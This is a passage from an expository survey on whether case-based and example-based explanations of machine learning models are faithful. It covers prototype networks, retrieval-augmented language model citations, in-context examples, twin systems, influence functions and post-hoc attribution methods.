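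In the penguin example, the top-k method has to list two prototypes. If the list contains only the royal's beak, the other four scores could be anything from 0 to 8, and the combination that most favours the emperor gives it 216 points to the royal's 120. Adding the second-highest score, the 3 for the emperor's neck patch, limits the remaining scores to at most 3. The combination that most favours the emperor then gives it 81 points to the royal's 95, so the answer has to be "royal". The second prototype is evidence *against* that answer, so a display that showed only supporting evidence would leave it out.

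Real networks need much longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven collections of images, starting with ten prototypes per class, and calculated how many the top-k method had to list on average:

| Collection | Prototypes at the start | Needed on average | When correct | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
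| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The lists are so long partly because there are so many rival classes. Ten prototypes may be enough to determine the right species' total, but the explanation also has to rule out 199 other species. If all the weights are 1 and the lowest score on the list is t, a rival with none of its ten prototypes on the list could still reach a total of 10t, so the list has to continue until t is quite small.

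Soria and colleagues conclude that, for the networks they trained, nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which list a fixed number of prototypes, are misleading. These averages don't support so strong a claim. On Stanford Cars, for example, correct predictions needed 12.3 prototypes on average, but a fair share of them may have needed fewer than ten. The standard is also strict, as it is for sufficient reasons with nearest neighbours, because the limits allow combinations of scores that no photograph would produce. Shorter lists would probably be enough if only real images counted. On CUB200, though, the average list is more than twenty times as long as a list of ten prototypes, and a gentler standard seems very unlikely to close all of that gap.

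Results for the other two methods are counted in pairs of prototypes and positions, so they are not directly comparable with those for top-k. On CIFAR-10, where the feature map has a single position, the triangle inequality needed 8.7 pairs on average, while top-k needed 41.4 prototypes. On CUB200, the triangle inequality needed about 671 pairs for correct predictions and 98,000 for wrong ones, which is every prototype at all 49 positions. The hypersphere method did not finish within two days on the larger images.

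Soria and colleagues suggest that an explanation's length could indicate how uncertain the prediction is, since wrong predictions needed longer explanations in every dataset where they had wrong predictions to examine. They agree that people can't use explanations with hundreds or thousands of parts, but consider this a finding about prototype networks rather than a weakness of their method.

### What the newer networks' evaluations measure

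ProtoPNet has many successors, and some of them change what an explanation has to contain. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIPNet, using 22 measures. They drew the pictures for all three networks with PRP, which avoids simply enlarging the grid.

ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype, and it changes the fourth step. ProtoPNet keeps a prototype's highest score, while ProtoPool subtracts the average score over all positions from the highest. This change is meant to produce prototypes that respond to one small area. Suppose a prototype's highest score is 6 in each of two photographs, but its average is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Its final scores are then 5 and 2. A heat map that marks the best position would show the same value of 6 in both photographs,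 so the explanation would also have to include the average to account for the difference.

PIPNet processes the feature map further and reads the result directly as a set of similarity maps. It stores no prototype vectors and compares nothing with training patches, so the program has to search for patches that illustrate each prototype after training is over. When comparing ProtoPNet with other networks, Chen and colleagues had already warned that prototypes found by looking for whatever activates a filter most strongly take no part in the computation, so explanations based on them are not always faithful. By that standard, PIPNet's similarity maps are part of its reasoning, but its example patches are not.

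Benchmarks can also assume the property that is in dispute. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) built ProtoScore, which rates prototype methods for images and time series. They left out "reasoning-completeness", the degree to which an explanation describes all the internal workings of a model, because they argue that prototype models meet this requirement by design, since the explanation is equivalent to the model itself. That would be true of an explanation containing every score, every weight and the entire convolutional network. A user who sees ten rectangles gets much less, and the results of Soria and colleagues indicate how much less. ProtoScore does separately measure whether explanations reflect a model's reasoning correctly, so it still tests faithfulness in part.

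The evaluation of one recent design concentrates on appearance. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) uses whole training images as prototypes and displays the few that the network activates most. Kim and Ha rate the displayed images in three ways. They measure how much the images look like the new image, using two standard measures of visual similarity. They also train the network on broad categories only and check whether the displayed images belong to the same narrower category as the new one, since a doctor might want an example of the same subtype of cancer. Finally, they measure how much information about the new image the displayed ones contain. The network's average scores on these three measures, over five image collections, were 17%, 105% and 42% higher than those of the strongest earlier networks. It also had the highest average accuracy, 87.6%.

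None of the three ratings shows whether the prediction depended on the displayed images. The first measures plausibility. The second measures a match in detail that the network did not need, since it only had to name the broad category. The third measures how the examples relate to the input, not to the decision. Kim and Ha also report a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. Under other settings, the network reached 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its explanations were rated lower.

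The better argument for faithfulness is in the network's equations. It works in several rounds. In each round it gives every prototype an activation, and these activations add up to 1. It also updates a vector z that will determine the label:

new z = σ((1 − α) × old z + α × M × activations).

Here M contains the encoded labels of the prototypes, α sets how fast z changes, and σ is a function that largely confines values to the range from 0 to 1. The new image does not appear in this formula, so it can influence the label only by changing the activations. The prediction is therefore made through the prototypes, much as in a weighted vote among neighbours.

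The displayed images may still differ from the prototypes used in the prediction, for two reasons. First, the program chooses which images to display using the activations from the last round, while the label depends on those from earlier rounds. This makes little difference if the activations have settled by then. Second, training encourages the network to spread its activation over about three prototypes on average, but it may use many more for an individual image, and the user would not see the extra ones.

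Because this network stores a label with each prototype, one could test it like a system that retrieves a case, by changing the labels of the displayed images. The same test would be uninformative for ProtoPNet, because after training, its link between a prototype and a species exists only in the weights of the linear layer. Changing the label of the original photograph has no effect until the network is retrained.

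## Do language models that retrieve examples decide by them?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, hold so much information that it can often answer a question without looking anything up. Past cases may still appear as a collection that the program searches, as documents that it cites, as examples in its instructions, or as an analogy that it gives as a reason. However they appear, the model might have given the same answer without the cases that the reader sees beside it.

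### Mixing neighbours with a model

The easiest design to check is one of the older ones. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined an ordinary language model with a nearest-neighbour search. The case base is a collection of text. As *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) describes it, a text of n words yields n − 1 cases, each made up of the words up to some point and the word that came next. To predict a word, the program finds the stored beginnings whose embeddings are closest to the current text and gives each of their next words a probability that falls with distance. It then mixes these probabilities with the model's own, using the formula in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023):

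p(word) = λ × p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word).

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the neighbours count. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the program is completing the sentence "The bank looked at the application and it was …":

| Next word | Neighbours | Model | Mixture | Share due to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 73% |
| approved | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 8% |

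The program writes "approved", although the neighbours strongly favoured "refused". The neighbours were used in the computation, but a reader who saw only them would expect the wrong word. With λ and both sets of probabilities, the reader can recompute the result and see that the neighbours did not change the word chosen, since the model alone would also have chosen "approved". The program would have written "refused" only if λ had been above 0.3.

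This accounting is exact, but it covers only the search. Khandelwal and colleagues drew the neighbours from the same text that had trained the model, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Adding the search lowered the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) by 2.9, to 15.79. A sentence in that collection can affect a prediction both as a neighbour and through the parameters it helped to train, and the 8% includes only the first effect. The distances also come from the model's own embeddings, so the reader doesn't learn why the stored sentences counted as similar.

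### Citing a document afterwards

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is now much more common. The program searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model then writes an answer that cites the passages. This design has no λ. Passages and parameters can both affect every word, and the program doesn't record how much each contributed.

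In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. The reader cannot detect this, because a model that had used the passage would have written the same answer with the same citation.

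They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its maker trained for this kind of task. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four words or word fragments, added it to a different document and asked the question again. If the model cites the source of its claim, adding the phrase to another document shouldn't make the model cite that document. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

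Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

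On four collections of questions, planting four words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims. These rates are far below 57%, but the model was different, and Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers, including those that did not repeat the phrase. They also added a control, which matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited such a document somewhere in its answer 100% of the time before planting and 79% to 90% of the time afterwards, so the high rate afterwards does not show that planting attracted citations.

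Moving a citation this way shows that a citation can follow matching words, but not where the answer came from, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, because the altered passage does contain the words of the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on one of the four collections. This isn't very surprising, because the rewards did not depend on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, and their study could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points.

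van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at the citing decision inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model the same question with a sentence that answered it and with an unrelated sentence. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, to see which ones changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. Much depended on whether the document named the same thing as the question, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the most decisive factors, as one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the production of the answer.

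They could also control citations and answers separately. Making the parts they had identified a fifth stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. However, the unrelated sentences in their test were random facts of the same form, so a matching name was usually enough to recognise the useful document. A harder test would include sentences about Uganda that do not mention its capital.

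### Changing the fact in the passage

The test of changing a retrieved case's stored answer has an equivalent for passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. An answer with the false value must have come from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute an answer that keeps the original value to the model's parameters. They found these rates:

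| Model | Parameters | Claims that kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

Most claims therefore followed the passages, a better result than the planting tests might suggest. But some claims kept the original value, even though none of the passages contained it any longer. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these claims, about as often as to the others.

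The rates depend on how the researcher changes the value. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the original date in 4.6% of claims when the false one was 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, so the true date could still appear there. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers included the date in the passage, the date the model would otherwise have given and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The test had not allowed for this kind of answer, which is probably the most useful one for a reader.

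Developers usually check citations with software that tests whether a passage supports a claim. Four such programs did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's parameters. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from its parameters and picks a citation that agrees. This explanation is sound in ordinary use, where the passage and the parameters usually agree and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong. It doesn't quite fit their own experiment, because the cited passages gave a different value, which a good checker should have detected.

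Agreement between the passage and the model's parameters also limits what the substitution test can establish. The 7-billion model could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of these. So being able to answer from memory doesn't mean that a model did so. When the two sources agree, either would have been enough, just as deleting any one of five unanimous neighbours changes nothing. The test shows which source the model follows when they conflict, which is fair but inconclusive evidence about the ordinary case.

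Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect when a model answered from memory without altering the passages. The best signals compared the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. But when a detector of this kind flagged a claim as coming from memory, it was right at most 45% of the time. It mainly detected whether the model could have answered without the passages. For now, a better way to check a doubtful citation is to change the passage and ask again, which works with any model whose prompt the user can edit.

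### Cases in the prompt

*Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) lists work on case-based systems in which a language model judges how similar two cases are, adapts an old answer, or acquires new cases. The model's task affects what the retrieved cases can explain.

If the model only judges similarity, a reader can still inspect the rest of the process. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) extends AA-CBR, the debate between past cases, to cases that nobody has broken down into factors. A language model determines which cases are relevant. A reader could follow the debate but would have to trust the model's judgements of relevance, much as users of a deep nearest-neighbour classifier have to trust its embeddings.

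The position is weaker if the model also produces the answer. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) writes this step as

new solution = Reuse(new problem, retrieved cases).

The estate agent's rule had to start from the price of the retrieved flat. A language model that performs the "Reuse" step receives the retrieved cases, but its answer can depend on the new problem alone.

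To find out whether it does, one can remove or relabel the cases. Most such experiments use worked examples chosen at random or in advance, not cases retrieved for their similarity, so they are indirect evidence about CBR systems. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight classification tasks with no examples, with eight correctly labelled examples, and with eight whose labels he had systematically swapped. These are some of the accuracies:

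| Task | No examples | Eight correct | Eight swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On the film reviews, 89.8% of the answers with correct examples were the same as with no examples, so the examples mattered to only about one answer in ten when tested by deletion. They mattered to nearly half when tested by relabelling. The model can fall back on its parameters when the examples are removed, whereas false labels conflict with those parameters. A nearest-neighbour program choosing between two labels would have reversed every answer when the labels were swapped, because it relies only on the examples. The language model followed the swapped labels for 52.6% of the reviews, so it was using both the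 examples and its parameters.

On the duplicate questions, examples with swapped labels raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. The model must have learned something from the examples other than their labels, perhaps what kind of question pairs the task contains. If a bank's model used past records this way, the bank could not explain a decision by saying that similar firms had received the same one, even though removing the records would have changed the decision.

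Other models and longer prompts give different results. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted swapped sentiment labels, but only after many more examples than it needed to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn tasks with swapped labels from examples. Even a single example can affect performance. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), two Llama models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When given one example, they did best on all three datasets if it showed a sentence that did follow. A third model, Mistral, did not show this pattern.

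Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, which was wrong for the test item. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, from between 51% and 86% with a balanced set of labels. An earlier finding, that random labels barely reduce accuracy, had seemed to suggest that models pay little attention to the labels in their examples. Liu treats the drop as a failure, which it is for the user, but a nearest-neighbour program with eight cases labelled "cat" would also answer "cat" every time. In this respect, the models behaved like case-based systems.

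The models may have used the retrieved examples without comparing the cases. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". This shows that the models took their vocabulary from the examples, but these averages cannot show whether they favoured the label of the most similar example. One could test that by changing only that example's label, then only the least similar example's label, and comparing the effects.

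A bank could run such checks on its own system. Suppose its model receives five records and refuses the applicant. The bank can rerun the model with no records, with the records of unrelated firms, and with the decisions in the original records reversed. If the model refuses every time, the refusal did not depend on the records, and a letter that cites them as the reason would be misleading. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the bank should repeat each run.

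### An analogy offered as a reason

A language model may also mention a case that no program retrieved. It might write that an applicant resembles a bakery that failed after losing its only large customer. The bakery may be real, inaccurately recalled or invented.

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) introduced *analogical prompting*, which has the model recall three related problems and their solutions before it solves the new one. The model then continues from text that includes the recalled problems, so a researcher can alter them and see whether the answer changes. If the analogy comes after the answer, altering it cannot affect that answer, so a researcher has to test the analogy by what it predicts.

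*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies such a test to explanations that models give of their own answers. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their choices. Five language models then acted as the observers, predicting the answers for records that differed in at most two attributes. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To compare models, the study divides this gain by the largest possible one:

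normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The eighteen models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

A plausible explanation might help observers even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. The study therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the model family, which is evidence that they contain something another model could not work out. This difference is a small part of the total benefit, though. For the Claude models, the normalised gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models.

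Between about 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

The study did not test analogies, and its results may not apply to them. Observers know what to look for in the next record when an explanation names an attribute, but with the bakery analogy they have to guess whether the bakery's size, its trade or its one large customer mattered. The same method could still measure how much the analogy helps, by asking observers about one applicant that depends on a single customer, as the bakery does, and another that doesn't. As with the measures of consistency and sufficiency, a high score would not show whether the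 model actually made the comparison.

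## How do these explanations compare with post-hoc explanations of opaque models?

A bank can also let an opaque network decide and search for similar past cases afterwards. Its letter to a refused firm might list the same five records as a letter from a program that decided by counting those records' votes. If the bank then corrected the labels of three of the records, the voting program's decision could change at once, but the network's would stay the same until the bank retrained it, because the network uses parameters learned from all the records. The voting program's list describes how it reached its decision, while the post-hoc list is a hypothesis about the network that someone still has to test.

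### Finding cases for a network

In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model to measure the distance between cases. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes how this worked for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The program recorded the activations of the hidden layer, the units between input and output, for the new patient and every training patient. It then retrieved the training patients whose activations were closest to the new patient's.

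Caruana and colleagues explain a neural network's prediction for one patient by finding other patients with similar activations. A deep nearest-neighbour classifier uses similar distances, but it predicts by a vote among the nearest cases, whereas this network multiplies the activations by its output weights. The distance doesn't include those weights, so two patients can be far apart because of a unit that barely affects the prediction. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana and colleagues did not report detailed results or a trial with users.

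Keane and Kenny call a network paired with a separate case-based reasoner that works on the same data a *twin system*. The network makes the predictions, and the reasoner explains them by retrieving cases, using some description of what the network has learned to weight its search. They checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers, on 21 different systems, that fit this definition.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared seven ways of weighting the search. The best ones used *contributions*. In a linear model, the contribution of attribute i is its value times its weight:

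cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ.

Suppose a linear model scores risk with a weight of 5 on debt and 0.5 on the size of the loan, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Firm | Debt, loan size | Contributions | Squared distance by values | Squared distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.8, 0.2 | 4.0, 0.10 | – | – |
| P | 0.7, 0.9 | 3.5, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Q | 0.4, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.10 | 0.16 | 4.00 |

A search by plain values retrieves Q, whose requested loan is the same size, while a search by contributions retrieves P, whose debt is similar, because the model responds mostly to debt. A neural network has no single weight for each attribute, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with methods such as DeepLIFT, which works back through the network from an output to assign each input a share of it. Any error in that estimate can change which case the twin retrieves.

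### How closely a twin agrees with its network

Kenny and Keane measured *agreement*, the share of test inputs for which the twin's nearest cases give the same label as the network. These are some of their results:

| Data | Unweighted search | Weights from LIME | Contributions from DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Breast cancer | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Connect-4 (a board game) | 0.812 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
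| Average of seven tabular datasets | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| Average of five image tests | 0.849 | – | 0.996 |

For images, the unweighted search compared activations, much as Caruana and colleagues had done. The last row is therefore good evidence that contributions follow the network's classifications more closely than activations do.

The figures are probably higher than a bank would see in practice. Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network had misclassified, to get a clean comparison of the weighting methods. Agreement was lower when they left those cases in, although the ranking of the methods barely changed. The contributions also depend on the network's answer, because when there are several classes the program calculates them for the class the network predicted. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, mention that this leads the search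 to neighbours with the same predicted class.

Two systems can also agree on labels for different reasons. On the credit data, the unweighted search used none of the network's weights but agreed with it 97.1% of the time. Keane and colleagues consider close agreement between the twin and the network credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. Kenny and Keane had more cautiously described their approach as much closer to justification than to transparency, and the evidence fits that description better.

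In one of their examples, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved three training images labelled 0 that looked rather like a 6. These images make the mistake understandable, so a reader could easily conclude that they caused it. Testing that would require retraining the network without them.

### Estimating the effect of a training case

An *influence function* estimates what such retraining would do. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

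I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training case, z′ is the query, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how small changes in each parameter would affect the loss on z, and the Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the average training loss. Together, H⁻¹ and ∇L(z) indicate how the parameters would move if z counted for less in training, and ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query. With n training cases, deleting z would raise the loss on z′ by about I(z, z′)/n, so a large positive score means that z supported the answer.

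To see what the formula approximates, suppose an estate agent values every flat in a street at the average of five past sales. The sales were 280,000, 290,000, 300,000, 310,000 and 370,000, so the valuation is 310,000. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the most expensive sale is 310,000 − 370,000 = −60,000. Dividing by five gives an estimated change of −12,000 if the agent deletes that sale. The average of the other four sales is 295,000, so the true change is −15,000. The estimate falls short because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny reduction in the sale's weight to its complete removal. With a thousand sales, the two figures would be almost the same.

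The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely reach such a point, so they need further approximations, and the usual ones change what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) calls the new quantity the proximal Bregman response, which is roughly the effect of removing a case while keeping the network close to its current parameters and predictions.

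The Hessian is also too large to use directly. For the 67-million-parameter model in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, it would contain about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers. One shortcut, GradSim, ignores the curvature and compares the two gradients. Another, K-FAC, builds an approximate Hessian from much smaller matrices.

Actual retraining is an imperfect standard too. Sindlinger and colleagues note that its result depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. Retraining without one case can also miss effects that only a group of cases has, just as deleting one of five unanimous neighbours can.

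### Minimal tests for retrieved examples

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three tests that any method of choosing similar training examples should pass:

- **Model randomisation.** The program ranks the training cases by relevance to a query, first for the trained model and then for a model with random parameters. The two rankings should have little in common, because a method that returns the same cases for both is ignoring the model.
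- **Identical class.** The most relevant case should belong to the class that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on those. For a correctly classified cat, the most relevant case should be another cat, even if the model only had to separate group A from group B.

They ran the tests on six collections of images, texts and tables. The last two columns give average success rates:

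| How the program measures relevance | Passes randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the inputs | no | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity over all hidden layers | no | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, corrected for length | yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
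| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The plain influence function did badly because it gives higher scores to cases with long vectors. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0), a very similar case has (1, 0), and an unusual case has (2, 20). Their dot products with the query are 1 and 2, so the unusual case scores higher even though its vector is nearly perpendicular to the query's. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so the similar case scores 1 and the unusual case about 0.1. In the experiments, a few extreme cases kept appearing as the explanation for queries of quite different classes.

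Hanawa and colleagues treat only the randomisation test as a test of faithfulness. The other two test plausibility, since a user would reject "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". The distinction matters especially for influence functions, because a wrongly labelled dog may have strongly affected how the network classifies a cat. A method that returns that dog could be faithful and still fail the class test. However, a case that is returned for every query explains little about any of them.

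The high score of the gradient cosine on the class test follows partly from its formula. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′),

where g and g′ are the gradients, x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities after subtracting 1 from the entry for the case's label. If a model gives an approved firm a 70% chance of approval, r is (−0.3, 0.3). For a refused firm with a 20% chance, it is (0.2, −0.2). With two classes, cos(r, r′) is always 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones, so the measure has a strong preference for cases with the predicted label. The whole gradient still adds something, because the r part alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

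Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because distance in the last hidden layer passes it while ignoring the output weights. The test rules out methods that ignore the model, but a bank would need further evidence before telling a firm that certain records led to its refusal.

### Influence estimates for language models

Retraining a large language model for every deleted document is infeasible, so researchers have often checked influence estimates by testing whether they rank documents that state the right fact highly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which a word-matching search found documents stating a fact better than TrackStar, an influence method designed for large models.

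These results are hard to interpret because a model may have learned a fact from documents that never state it directly. If so, an influence method that ranked those documents first would be correct.

Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by training one model on all the training sentences and a second only on those without a certain property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the sentences that had it. The researchers then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The properties included grammatical patterns, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", and facts, such as the capital of Poland.

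On average, highly influential sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property itself. The share and kind of relevant sentences varied with the method, the model and the property. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is little training data for a modern language model. The result supports presenting influential examples as leads to investigate, but a claim that a particular document taught the model its answer would need a direct test.

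*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* validated its influence scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. The paper warns that even this check does not mean the scores predict how much retraining would change the model. Su and colleagues' removal test for wrapper boxes took much less computation because it did not retrain the network.

### Scores for attributes

Most post-hoc explanations score attributes and show no past cases. LIME alters the input many times at random, has the model classify each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Keane and Kenny point out that Nugent and Cunningham had already built local linear models this way in the mid-2000s and used the coefficients to weight a search for similar cases. SHAP gives each attribute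 a Shapley value, and the values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, often the average prediction.

Unlike a list of neighbours, these scores indicate which attributes mattered. But LIME samples at random, so it can give different scores on two runs. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) found that explanations from LIME and SHAP could differ considerably between almost identical inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree about which attributes matter most, and that practitioners lack a principled way to choose between them.

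The scores can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that relied on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for real records. The classifiers switched to a harmless rule for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations could make a discriminatory classifier look harmless.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can answer much of this criticism. More samples reduce the random variation in LIME, and altered inputs that resemble real records make the switch harder to exploit. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because each may correctly summarize the model in a different region. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all fit a simple function to the model but differ in the region they cover and in how they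 measure error.

Lists of nearest neighbours can also be unstable and open to manipulation, but a changed list still shows the votes that produced the new prediction. If two LIME explanations differ, a user needs further tests to tell whether the model's behaviour changed or only LIME's random sample did.

### Should anyone explain an opaque model?

Cynthia Rudin, who co-created ProtoPNet, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, an individual applicant cannot easily tell whether she is among the other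 10%.

Rudin also disputes that opaque models are needed for accuracy, at least when the data are tables of meaningful attributes. In one of her examples, a short set of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. Her argument is strong for the bank, whose records are a table of this kind. If a nearest-neighbour program or a short list of rules does as well as the network, the bank gains little by using the network and loses a reliable account of its decisions.

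The argument is less decisive for photographs and text. A program that votes among embeddings still relies on an opaque network to measure similarity. Rudin's ProtoPNet has a readable last layer, but an explanation that shows only a few of its prototypes is also simpler than the model. The choice is between an exact report of the last step and a tested approximation of the whole process, and a bank could reasonably want both.

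Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees supports using tested post-hoc methods. An approximation may be good enough for a particular purpose if someone has measured its errors on the inputs that matter. An engineer looking for mislabelled records can tolerate many false leads from an influence function because she will check each record anyway. A firm that the bank has refused cannot retrain the bank's network, so it needs an explanation that the bank has already tested.

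### Dodge's case against cases

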